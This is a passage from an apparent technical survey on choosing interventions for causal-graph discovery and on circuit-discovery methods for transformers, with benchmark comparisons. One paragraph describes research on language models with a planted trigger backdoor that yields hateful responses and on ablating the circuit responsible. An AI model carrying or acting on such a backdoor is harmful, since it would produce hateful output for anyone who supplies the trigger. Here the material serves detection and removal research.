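For a complete graph of 144 variables, ω is 144 and the formula gives eight experiments, the same as the binary design. The number is smaller if the largest undirected clique is smaller, either because the graph is sparse or because passive data have already oriented many edges. In a chain with no v-structures, ω is 2, so a single experiment that sets every second variable is enough. If the largest undirected clique has nine members, four experiments are enough, whether the graph has 144 variables or 15,000. Hauser and Bühlmann point out that the experimenter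 can achieve the same bound without adapting to results, by numbering the colours in binary after the passive run and using one experiment per digit, which fixes all the targets at once.

OptUnb can set more variables than necessary. Suppose variables 1, 2 and 3 all have edges to one another, 4 has an edge only to 3, and no directions are known. The colouring needs three colours, with 1 and 4 sharing the first. OptUnb then sets 1, 2 and 4, which leaves at most the edge between 1 and 2 undirected. Setting variable 3 alone would reveal the same directions, because both targets separate the same pairs. Hauser and Bühlmann suggest rounding ω/2 down and starting with the least common colours, but this doesn't guarantee the smallest target.

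### How much the choice of target matters

Hauser and Bühlmann tested both rules on 4,000 random models with linear mechanisms and Gaussian noise, 1,000 each with 10, 20, 30 and 40 variables. Each variable had three edges on average. They compared the rules with three simpler ones:

- a random variable
- a random variable that still had an undirected edge, which is an informed random choice
- the variable with the most neighbours

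When every experiment was assumed to give error-free results, OptUnb needed the fewest targets but altered slightly more variables in total than the informed random choice. OptSingle also beat the informed random choice, but by much less than the informed random choice beat the purely random one. Picking the variable with the most neighbours did as well as OptSingle, to within statistical error, and is much simpler to compute. Most of the benefit therefore came from avoiding variables whose edges were all already directed.

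With finite samples, the advantage of the optimised rules depended on the amount of data. At 5,000 samples per target, they were noticeably better than random choice. At 500 samples and 30 variables, neither optimised rule differed significantly from the informed random choice, and at 50 samples, even purely random targets gave equally accurate graphs. With so little data, errors in estimating the graph mattered more than which edges the experiments could in principle direct. Zhang and Nanda used 500 prompts for each attention head, which is in the range where optimising made no clear difference, although a network is not a linear Gaussian model and extra prompts take little compute.

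Both rules also assume that the estimated essential graph is correct. *FOCUS* (Xu and Zhang, 2026) drops this assumption and starts with no data. For each sample, its method either observes passively or sets one variable. It looks for the alternative model that the current mix of experiments distinguishes least well from the best estimate, then favours experiments that would distinguish the two. It stops once, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated graph is correct and every edge weight is within a chosen error.

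Xu and Zhang prove that the expected number of samples grows in proportion to log(1/δ), where δ is the risk of a wrong answer, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Reducing that risk from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand should therefore roughly double the number of samples. This kind of stopping rule would be useful for deciding how many prompts to run, but the proof assumes linear mechanisms with Gaussian noise in every variable, whereas a transformer's mechanisms are nonlinear and have no noise of their own.

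Random choice also does well in large random graphs. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* shows that in dense graphs of N variables, the share of arrows with the wrong direction has a small average and typically deviates from it by at most the order of 1/√N. In sparse graphs the deviation is of the order of (log N)/√N, which also shrinks as N grows, but the average need not shrink. Careful targeting can therefore improve little on random choice in a large dense graph, but it may help more in a sparse one.

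The paper's simulations covered graphs of 30 to 2,000 variables and targeted a quarter, half or three quarters of the variables in each. The results varied less as the graphs grew, except in the family most dominated by a few highly connected variables. Each setting had only ten runs and used an approximate search for the best causal order. The paper also lists as a limitation that its random graphs lack modules and hierarchy, which matters for transformers because their layers form a hierarchy.

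### Fixed budgets and unequal costs

An experimenter may be able to run too few experiments to identify the whole graph. *Optimal Experiment Design for Causal Discovery from Fixed Number of Experiments* (Ghassami, Salehkaleybar and Kiyavash, 2017) considers how to use a fixed number of single-variable experiments when all the targets must be chosen right after the passive run. If an undirected piece of the graph is a tree, setting its source reveals every direction in it. If the source is not a target, removing the targets from the tree splits it into parts, and the directions within the part that contains the source stay unknown.

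Good targets therefore leave only small parts. In a chain of 144 variables, three evenly spaced targets leave at most 35 of the 143 edges undirected. For trees too large to try every combination of targets, Ghassami and colleagues repeatedly split the tree at a variable chosen so that no remaining part has more than half the probability of containing the source. They assume that triangles are rare, as in the tree-like gene networks of some bacteria, but a densely connected set of attention heads would contain many.

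A different limit applies when some variables are more costly to set than others. Lindgren, Kocaoglu and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Design for Cost-Aware Learning of Causal Graphs*, study the problem that *Cost-Optimal Learning of Causal Graphs* introduced. Each variable v has a cost w(v), and the experimenter pays it every time v is in a target. With labels of 0s and 1s, as in the binary design, the total cost is

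Σ w(v) · (number of 1s in the label of v)

and any two variables with an undirected edge between them need different labels. Minimising the number of experiments is easy on a chordal graph, but Lindgren and colleagues prove that minimising this total is NP-hard, even if every variable costs the same. NP-hard means that no efficient method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

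The 2017 paper proposed a greedy method. Among groups of variables with no undirected edges between them, it finds the one with the highest total intervention cost and gives it the all-zero label, so the experimenter never sets those variables. It then repeats the search on the remaining variables, giving each later group the available label with the fewest 1s. Lindgren and colleagues add a step that rounds the costs, and prove that the total cost is then at most slightly more than twice the minimum, provided the design may use a few more experiments than necessary. In their simulations the greedy method came close to the minimum. On graphs of 10,000 variables it took 5 seconds, compared with 128 seconds for an exact solver.

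They also examined the trade-off between cost and the number of experiments, again with 10,000 variables but with at most ten targets per experiment. A design with 510 experiments was close to the lower bound of 506. Using 561 experiments, 10 per cent more, reduced the total cost by 22 per cent. In a neural network, each head's cost could represent how much ablating it disrupts the rest of the computation. A researcher could give some heads an infinite cost, as long as no undirected edge joined any two of them.

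### Checking a proposed graph

Researchers can often check a proposed graph with fewer experiments than they would need to find it from scratch. Choo and colleagues show how many experiments this takes if the proposed graph fits the passive data. The number depends on the graph's covered edges. An edge a→b is covered if a and b have the same parents, apart from a itself. Reversing a covered edge always gives another graph that fits the same passive data, so experimenters have to rule out each of these reversals to confirm the proposed graph.

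Choo and colleagues prove that a set of experiments confirms the proposed graph exactly when, for every covered edge that passive data left undirected, at least one experiment intervenes on exactly one of its ends. If each experiment intervenes on a single variable, the smallest sufficient set of experiments targets the smallest set of variables that includes at least one end of each of these edges. This set is easy to compute because covered edges never form a cycle, even if one ignores their directions.

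In a chain, the only covered edges are those at the source, so checking a proposed chain of 144 variables takes one experiment, compared with seven to find it. In a complete graph of the same size, the covered edges join neighbours in the causal order, so checking takes 72 experiments, compared with 143 to find the graph. If each experiment can set up to k variables, checking takes about 1/k as many experiments as it does with one variable at a time, and at most one more than that quotient rounded up. For the complete graph with k = 8, this is nine or ten experiments.

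Finding the true graph takes at least as many experiments as checking it, but the experimenter can't compute the number needed for checking without knowing the graph. *Active causal structure learning with advice* (2023) shows that this number differs by at most a factor of two among graphs that fit the same observational data, so computing it for any one of them gives a good estimate.

Choo and colleagues also give a search method that needs at most on the order of log N times as many experiments as checking the true graph. In each undirected piece, the method finds a clique whose removal leaves parts of at most half the size, intervenes on its members one at a time, and then repeats the process on the pieces that are still undirected. No method can guarantee a better factor, because none can do so on the chain.

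### Recovering only part of a graph

Someone studying a circuit may care about the directions of only some edges. Choo and Shiragur (2023), in *Subset verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs*, ask how many experiments are needed to find them. If the graph is known and the experiments only have to confirm those directions, an efficient algorithm finds the smallest set of variables to intervene on. After we remove the edges whose directions are already known from observational data, the variables in each connected piece form a tree of causes and effects. For each chosen edge that remains, the variables that would reveal its direction if intervened on alone form an unbroken run along one branch of this tree. The algorithm finds the fewest variables that include at least one from every run.

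If the graph is unknown, limiting the question to a few edges may not help. One simple method is to set at least one end of every chosen edge, which reveals all their directions. Choo and Shiragur construct graphs where an experimenter who doesn't know the graph may have to set nearly as many variables as this method requires, even though a single well-chosen experiment would reveal the same directions.

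The prospects are better when the chosen edges are all those within one group of variables, such as the 26 heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues identified. The number of experiments is then at most on the order of the logarithm of the group's size, multiplied by the number needed to check the whole graph. The logarithm depends on the 26 heads instead of all 144, but the second factor still depends on the entire model. In simulations of directing all the edges near a randomly chosen variable, the method that achieves this bound used fewer experiments than algorithms for the full graph, even when those algorithms stopped once they had found the relevant directions.

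## How interpretability researchers choose what to ablate and patch

The designs above assume that the causal graph's arrows are unknown and experiments are scarce. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, know the wiring from the network's code, run experiments on a computer they control, and usually want to explain a single behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, so they have little reason to ration interventions. They can test every component, or estimate what the tests would show, and keep the components that matter for the behaviour.

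Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues describe the usual workflow in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). The researcher chooses a behaviour, prompts that elicit it and a score that measures it, and decides how finely to divide the network, for example into attention heads or single neurons. The researcher then runs many patching experiments to remove every component and connection that the behaviour doesn't need. The methods below differ in how they do this patching.

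### Sweeps and path patching

The simplest method is a sweep, in which researchers patch each component in turn and record how much the score changes. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, give a small example with a network that classifies sounds from their spectrograms. They ran it on a recording of rain and replaced the output of one feed-forward block with its output on a recording of a vacuum cleaner. Doing this in the first layer raised the logit for "vacuum cleaner" from 0.002 to 7.753. Patching any one of the first three blocks changed the network's answer.

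Testing every connection in GPT-2 small takes far more runs than testing each of its 144 heads. Each head reads the residual stream through separate query, key and value projections. The query and key determine which tokens the head attends to, and the value determines what it copies from them. A graph that counts these three inputs separately and includes the MLP blocks and the model's input and output has 32,491 connections, consistent with the roughly 32,000 that Conmy and colleagues report.

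A sweep over heads can't show whether a head affects the output directly or through later heads. Wang and colleagues separated the two with path patching, working backwards from the logits. They first patched each head's path to the logits, excluding routes through other heads, and found the three name movers and the two heads that lower the right answer's logit. They then patched each head's path into the name movers' queries and found four more heads, which make the name movers attend less to the repeated name. Further rounds led back to the heads that detect the repetition.

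Each round required its own sweep, with at least one patched run per head. The resulting 26 heads make up 1.1 per cent of the pairs of head and token position. Studying attention patterns between rounds and deciding what to trace next took more effort than the runs, and later methods try to automate this work.

### Removing connections one by one

Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit Discovery. It measures damage by the KL divergence between the original network's next-token probabilities and those of the altered network. This quantity is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. The algorithm works as follows:

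1. Start with the full graph and visit the components in order from the output back to the input.
2. For each connection into the current component, replace what it carries with its value on the corrupted prompt. Connections removed earlier stay corrupted.
3. If the KL divergence rises by less than a threshold τ, remove the connection for good. Otherwise restore it.

The algorithm runs one forward pass per connection for each prompt pair. In GPT-2 small, that is up to 32,491 passes per pair, or about 16 million for 500 pairs. The number of passes grows at most with the square of the number of components, because the algorithm visits each connection once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) mistakenly write in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that the number grows exponentially.

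One of the original tests of ACDC used sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 connections, all of which researchers had already found by hand. On the indirect object task, it tended to miss the heads that work against the right answer, because removing them doesn't hurt the score. Its agreement with that task's hand-found circuit of 1,041 connections, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.869 when the score was KL divergence but only 0.589 when it was the logit difference. In another task, the result depended on the order in which ACDC visited the connections.

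### Estimating every effect from one gradient

Attribution patching avoids separate runs by using the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes as an activation changes slightly. One backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every activation at once. If a is a component's activation and L is the score, the estimated effect of patching is

ΔL ≈ (a corrupted − a clean) · ∂L/∂a

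with the gradient taken on the clean run. The method needs two forward passes, to get both values of a, and one backward pass, however many components there are. Syed and colleagues applied it to connections, multiplying the change in what the sending component writes by the gradient at the receiving component's input. They then ranked the connections by the size of the estimate and kept the top k.

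A backward pass takes roughly twice the compute of a forward pass, so 500 prompt pairs take about as much compute as 2,000 forward passes. Even the binary design, with eight joint experiments on 144 heads, would need 4,000. The two procedures answer different questions, but someone who only wants to know which components matter may see no need for an optimal design because of this difference in compute.

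Attribution patching assumes that the score changes linearly between the two activations. Suppose the score equals the activation a when a is below 1 and stays at 1 for larger values, and that a is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching lowers the score from 1 to 0, but the gradient at a = 3 is zero, so attribution patching predicts no effect. If the score is KL divergence from the original network, attribution patching predicts no effect for any component, because the divergence is at its minimum on the clean run and all the gradients are therefore zero.

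The estimates can also be too large. On a small model that completes documentation for Python functions, Syed and colleagues found that they were about twice as large as the exact effects on average and explained only 27 per cent of the variation in those effects (R² = 0.27). Even so, across three tasks the method recovered circuits that researchers had found by hand better than ACDC did overall. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to ranking, since a method can choose the right connections without getting the size of each effect right.

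Researchers usually correct this by averaging the gradient over several points between the two activations, a technique called integrated gradients. With five evenly spaced points in the example above (0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3), the gradient is 1 at the first and 0 at the rest, so the average is 0.2. Multiplying this by the change of −3 gives an estimate of −0.6. With more points, the estimate approaches the true value of −1.

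Researchers use two versions of integrated gradients for connections. One moves the network's input from corrupted to clean in about five steps and computes gradients throughout the network at each step. The other moves each layer's activations separately, which multiplies the computation by the number of layers. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) also include a version that bends the path to avoid flat regions, with about twice the computation, in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their software has 13 discovery algorithms, and they recommend integrated gradients as the default.

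Another approach, RelP, changes the backward-pass rules for the network's nonlinear parts. A third approach checks the estimates with real interventions. Syed and colleagues got better results by using attribution patching to discard most connections and then running ACDC on the rest.

### Learning a mask

Mask learning treats the choice of components as an optimisation problem. Each component has a trainable number α between 0 and 1, and its activation becomes

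α · (its own value) + (1 − α) · (its value on the corrupted prompt)

Gradient descent adjusts all the αs together to preserve the behaviour, while a penalty pushes as many as possible towards 0. Bayat Makou and colleagues report using a mask over connections to find circuits in GPT-2 that were as faithful as those from ACDC or attribution patching, with fewer than half as many connections. The method also worked on a model with 13 billion parameters.

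However, each penalty strength produces a circuit of only one size. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) removes the penalty. At each training step, its method, MAttr, draws a random budget k and shifts all the components' scores by the same amount so that the αs add up to k. Because k varies, training produces a single ranking for every circuit size. Sweeping over penalty strengths with older masks took about 50 times as much computation. Arora and colleagues also prove that a single training step gives, in expectation, a form of integrated gradients. Mask learning therefore starts with much the same information as attribution patching and improves on it by trying combinations of components.

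MAttr looks for a circuit that preserves the behaviour when everything outside it is patched. JuntaLearner, the method in *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026), instead looks for sets of heads that destroy the behaviour when patched together. It gives every head a score, adds random noise to the scores, patches the k heads with the highest totals and updates the scores according to the damage. The sets start large, to catch effects that single patches miss (such as those hidden by backup heads), and then shrink to distinguish the heads from one another. On all three models tested, this schedule gave better circuits than training on single heads throughout.

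The table gives the cost of each method on GPT-2 small.

| Method | Passes per prompt pair | Result | Reported circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep over heads | 144 forward | ranking | none |
| Path patching | at least 144 forward per round | subgraph | 26 heads |
| ACDC | up to 32,491 forward | subgraph | 68 connections |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | ranking | any size |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | about 5 forward, 5 backward | ranking | any size |
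| Integrated gradients, activations | about 60 forward, 60 backward | ranking | any size |
| Learned mask | 1 forward, 1 backward per training step, often for thousands of steps | ranking or subgraph | under half the connections of ACDC's |

### Benchmark results in 2025 and 2026

Until 2025, researchers mostly judged methods by whether they recovered circuits that people had found by hand, which may themselves be wrong. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which instead measures how well a circuit works when everything outside it takes its value from a corrupted prompt:

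faithfulness = (score of circuit − score with everything patched) / (score of full network − score with everything patched)

They measure this at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the connections, and summarise the resulting curve with CPR and CMD. CPR is the area under the curve, so higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, so 0 is best. CPR can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out heads that reduce the logit difference can have a larger logit difference than the full network.

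*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on this benchmark. One entry, the hybrid ensemble, averages the scores of three attribution methods and a learned mask. Another recomputes attribution scores on resampled data and discards connections whose effect keeps changing sign. The table shows results on the indirect object task for GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5 (half a billion parameters).

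| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 | CPR, GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | about 0.25 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 2.30 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.82 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 |
| Resampled attribution | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 |

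The CMD and CPR in the same table row can't come from the same circuits, since a CPR (the area under the curve) of 1.85 implies a CMD of at least 0.85. Presumably, one selection keeps only components that help, and the other keeps components with strong effects in either direction. So even with a fixed method and task, the choice of components depends on whether researchers want the ones that produce the right answer or all the ones that affect it.

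On GPT-2 small, CMD barely separates the methods. On Qwen-2.5, exact patching does much worse than its approximations. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons: they could only run the exact method on fewer prompts, and effects measured one connection at a time may not predict what happens when many connections are patched together. In a model they trained to contain a known circuit, exact patching scored 0.28 at distinguishing the circuit's connections from the rest. A random ranking scored 0.44, and the best attribution method scored 0.81.

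Integrated gradients with input steps did best on average in 2025, but integrating gradients doesn't always improve on plain attribution patching. On difficult science questions in Llama 3.1 8B, plain attribution patching had a better CMD (0.18) than the two integrated versions (0.22 and 0.37). *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that RelP had the best CMD on three of five tasks with the same model, and the second best on the other two.

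By September 2026, MAttr led the benchmark's public leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Arora and colleagues point out that CPR rewards circuits for exceeding the full network and gives little weight to small circuits. Their own training benefits from the first flaw because it maximises the logit difference with no ceiling. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested MAttr's released circuits for whole components on 12 combinations of model and task and found an average CMD of about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for JuntaLearner. However, MAttr found behaviour-preserving circuits at smaller sizes.

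Vaidyanathan and colleagues also compared methods on 15 other combinations of model and task, using attention heads only and giving extra weight to small circuits. They measured faithfulness, as well as the share of the behaviour lost when the circuit itself is patched and that loss minus the average damage to other tasks.

| Method | Faithfulness | Behaviour lost | Lost minus side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
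| JuntaLearner, default settings | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Exact sweep over heads | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Attribution patching | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| MAttr | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

The sweep and the two gradient methods here rank heads by signed effect. Ranking the sweep's heads by absolute effect instead lowers its second score from 0.64 to 0.56. JuntaLearner, one of the newest methods, leads the oldest and simplest by 0.01, but this is little evidence that it is better, because the researchers chose its default settings by their median score on these same tasks.

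The sweep is also faster on smaller models, where it takes seconds to minutes and JuntaLearner takes two to eight times as long. On Llama 3.1, JuntaLearner is faster, taking about 15 minutes on the slowest task compared with 97 for the sweep. JuntaLearner's running time depends on the number of training steps, sets and prompts, and doesn't grow with the number of heads.

### What a ranking or a circuit leaves out

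After ranking components, researchers must decide how many to include in the circuit. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, using language models with a planted backdoor that produces a hateful response whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. They worked down a ranking of the units added in fine-tuning, trying larger and larger groups until one passed two tests. Ablating the group had to remove the behaviour on every test prompt, and keeping only that group had to preserve it, within sampling error. Ablating the resulting circuits removed the backdoor behaviour on at least 99.9 per cent of new prompts with the trigger.

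Tests like these confirm that a circuit accounts for a behaviour, but the circuit is not the causal graph that the counting results concern. A sweep over the heads of GPT-2 small gives 144 numbers, one for each head's effect on the final score, while the graph would specify which of the 9,504 possible arrows between heads exist. ACDC does return connections, but the 32,423 it removed in the number task may still exist in the network. They may matter on other prompts, or their effect may be too small to reach the threshold. Other circuits may also account for the same behaviour.

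A complete causal graph would not show which connections matter for choosing a name, because two heads can have a real arrow between them that makes no noticeable difference to the task. For someone studying one behaviour, the size of an effect is often more useful to know than whether it exists.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) argues that researchers need both a way to find candidate circuits and a score that ranks the better candidate higher. It tests scores on pairs of circuits of the same size, some from models whose true circuit is known, so that the search method does not affect the results.

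### Choosing targets from passive data

In causal discovery, researchers usually start with passive data to narrow down the targets for intervention. Most of the methods above skip this stage because it is practical to test everything. Mueller and colleagues tried one exception, a method that keeps a connection if one component's output closely resembles another's input. It needs no interventions, but its CMD was worse than a random ranking's on three of 11 combinations of model and task.

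*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) uses passive statistics only to propose targets, then tests them by ablation. For each of 2,000 prompts, Xu recorded the largest attention weight that each head gave to any token, and marked the head as "on" if that weight was above the head's median. A statistical model then estimated how strongly each head's state depended on every other head's, and a clustering algorithm grouped the most closely linked heads. Xu chose one group per model and prompt set, set its heads' outputs to zero, and compared the damage with that from zeroing five random groups of the same size.

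For 2,000 prompts, this takes 14,000 forward passes: one normal run, one run with the candidate group ablated and five control runs per prompt. A sweep that ablates each of the 256 heads in OLMo 1B, one of the models tested, would take 512,000. The proposals relied on more than statistics, because Xu also used labels from an earlier study of what each head attends to when choosing the number of clusters and the group to test.

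In two ordinary models with about a billion parameters, the groups passed on both prompt sets. Ablating one group, five heads in the first layer of OLMo 1B, raised the prediction error by 1.85, compared with an average of 0.60 for the random groups and 1.78 for all 16 heads in the layer. But the unablated model gave the right answer on only 1 per cent of these prompts, so there was little successful behaviour to explain. The random groups' effects also varied so widely that 1.85 was less than two standard deviations above their average.

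The clearest failure was in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many parallel MLP blocks. After Xu sorted the prompts by their route through these blocks, the head groups matched the known labels better than chance, by about three standard deviations. But ablating the chosen group lowered the prediction error. Passive statistics of this kind can't distinguish heads that work together on the output from heads that may switch on together only because they respond to the same earlier component.

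## Certifying agreement instead of finding one graph

Graph discovery and circuit discovery both aim for a single explanation, but several may fit all the measurements, and choosing between them may be neither possible nor necessary. An experimenter can instead keep every explanation that fits, intervene where their predictions differ, and stop once the remaining ones predict the same result for every intervention of interest. The number of interventions then depends on how many explanations the experimenter needs to tell apart, and only indirectly on the number of components.

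### Several circuits for one behaviour

The most systematic evidence that circuits are not unique comes from networks small enough to check exhaustively. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are 0s and 1s, and enumerated the candidate explanations. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, the study covered two approaches: finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and proposing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network. Several circuits reproduced the function without error, a single circuit had several interpretations, and several algorithms matched the same network. The number of valid explanations rose steeply with network size.

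Researchers can't enumerate every circuit in a language model, but they can repeat a search and check whether it finds the same one. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with five open Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt had five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again, and the model had to continue with the target. The words came from one of four bands, based on their frequency in the training data, or from all four bands together. For each model and word selection, the team ran ACDC, the algorithm that removes connections one by one, three times with fresh words, which produced 75 circuits in total.

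The circuits differed considerably, even between repeated runs. In the largest model, two circuits from the same word-frequency band shared on average only 38.5 per cent of their combined connections. Circuits from different bands shared 36.6 per cent, so changing the words' frequency altered the circuits little more than repeating the search did. In the smallest model, the figures were 79.5 per cent within a band and 76.3 per cent between bands.

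Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether these differences mattered by starting with the connections that appeared in all five conditions and adding those that appeared in only one. In the largest model, the added connections improved accuracy on the other conditions 97 per cent as much as on the condition they came from. In the smallest model, the figure was 81 per cent. The connections common to all five conditions recovered only 14 per cent of the circuit's accuracy in the largest model, but those common to most conditions recovered at least 99 per cent in every model except the smallest. The researchers conclude that ACDC picks from a class of interchangeable circuits. Their test procedure also found functionally different circuits in small transformers trained to follow two different rules, so it can detect real differences.

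However, the circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1 per cent accurate on common words, while circuits found with common words were only 71.7 per cent accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in how to carry out a circuit analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Comparing the connections of two differing circuits therefore doesn't show whether they are versions of one mechanism or do different things.

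Whether a circuit is unique also depends on the prompt. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative circuits are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident.

A narrow enough question can still have a unique answer. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer in the indirect object task. They copied the heads' activations from a donor prompt and counted a set as sufficient if the model switched to the donor's answer on more than 90 per cent of 2,048 prompt pairs. GPT-2 small needed three heads. In each of five models with the same architecture but different random starting weights, exactly one pair of heads was enough. This uniqueness depends on the threshold, since some of these five models needed three heads at 95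 per cent.

### What a claim has to specify

If the answer depends on the prompts, the threshold and the type of intervention, a claim about a circuit is incomplete without them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that every interpretability claim should specify three things:

- the estimand, which is the exact quantity that would answer the question
- the intervention class, which is the set of manipulations the claim concerns
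- the equivalence class, which is the set of explanations that the evidence can't distinguish

For the name movers in GPT-2 small, the estimand might be the average fall in the logit difference over Wang and colleagues' prompts, and the intervention class might be mean ablation of any set of heads. The equivalence class would then contain every circuit that correctly predicts the fall for each of those ablations. Allowing path patching as well could split this class, because two circuits may predict the same effects for ablating whole heads but different effects for patching individual connections. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

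They apply the same reasoning to a common claim about patching. If patching a set of components changes a behaviour, the set is sufficient to shift the model's output on average. Calling it *the* mechanism also implies that the behaviour needs this set and that no other set would suffice.

Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as a counterfactual claim about a particular input, which they consider much harder to verify than an average effect. Verifying such a claim seems easier in a neural network than in most sciences, because the network has no noise of its own and a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the component ablated to see what would have happened. Uniqueness is harder to establish because it requires ruling out every alternative in a stated class.

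In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They attribute this to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings. The figure depends on how readers interpret verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers may use without intending a causal claim.

An equivalence class can extend across networks. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models work in the same way without first describing how either one works. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, then check whether a model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other model. A score of 1 means the comparison doesn't distinguish the models. On the indirect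 object task, the average score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. But the test uses circuits from earlier studies to choose which components to alter, so any doubts about those circuits also apply to its results.

Some researchers think these requirements are unnecessary and that an explanation only has to be useful, for instance by improving performance on a well-chosen test task. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on the task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail elsewhere.

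### Interventional Separation Selection

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, present a procedure for ruling out such explanations, called Interventional Separation Selection (ISS). It starts from one observed input. Each permitted intervention has a cost that measures how far it departs from what was observed, and the experimenter sets a maximum cost, the radius R. The procedure has four steps:

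1. Collect the candidates, which are all the causal models in a chosen family that fit the observations.
2. Find a separating query. This is a permitted intervention, costing at most R, for which two of the remaining candidates predict different answers. By default, choose the cheapest.
3. Run this intervention on the real system and discard every candidate that predicted the wrong answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no separating query remains.

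Suppose one of the candidates correctly describes the real system. Step 3 never discards it, so it survives to the end. The survivors agree on every permitted intervention within R, so they all correctly predict how the real system responds to these interventions, including those nobody ran. The experimenter can check the stopping condition without knowing which candidate is correct, because it depends only on the survivors' predictions. The procedure must end if the list of candidates is finite, since every separating query removes at least one.

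The guarantee comes from the stopping rule, not from how the experimenter chooses queries. Picking separating queries at random gives an equally valid certificate but usually takes more queries. Collecting more passive data may never give a certificate, because interventions create some situations that never occur in passive data.

ISS also differs from Hauser and Bühlmann's interventional equivalence, which concerns graphs. ISS takes the arrows as given and tests how each variable responds to its parents. The candidates that remain may still have different mechanisms, provided that no permitted intervention reveals the difference.

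### How few queries can be enough

Suppose each answer is yes or no, and the candidates fall into C classes that interventions within the radius can distinguish. A sequence of k answers has at most 2ᵏ possible outcomes. If two classes produced the same outcome, the experimenter would issue the same certificate for both, and it would be wrong for one of them. In the worst case, any method therefore needs at least

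⌈log₂ C⌉

interventions, even if it chooses each one in light of earlier answers.

For 64 classes, this is six. If every combination of the 9,504 possible arrows between the heads of GPT-2 small were a separate class, it would be 9,504. The binary design needs only eight experiments because each one records all the heads it leaves alone, which provides far more information than a single yes or no. An experimenter who observes only the model's answer can't use this design and has to reduce C by considering fewer explanations or fewer interventions.

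Finding a separating query can also be difficult. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that deciding whether one exists within a given cost is NP-hard, even if every variable is 0 or 1 and has at most two parents. Their proof uses two candidates. The output of one follows a logical formula, and the output of the other is always 0. An intervention separates them only if it makes the formula true, so finding one requires solving the formula. The problem becomes manageable if each intervention changes only a few variables, because a computer can then try every combination.

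### The image-classifier test

Khanzadeh and colleagues tested ISS on networks that classify images of three handwritten digits. The first digit is a pointer that selects the left of the other two digits if it is below 5 and the right one otherwise. The correct label is whether the selected digit is 5 or more. Each digit also has a colour between green and red. In the images available for observation, digits of 5 or more were always reddish and smaller ones greenish, so a network could get the right answer by using either shape or colour.

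Accuracy on such images didn't show which one a network used. Networks trained only on images where colour matched size scored 100 per cent, higher than networks trained on other colourings, but a causal model based on shape was wrong for 32 per cent of the changes to their images that cost at most 1. In a separate test, ordinary image classifiers trained on 60,000 matching images made no errors on new images of the same kind, but gave the wrong label after 26 per cent of changes to a single digit.

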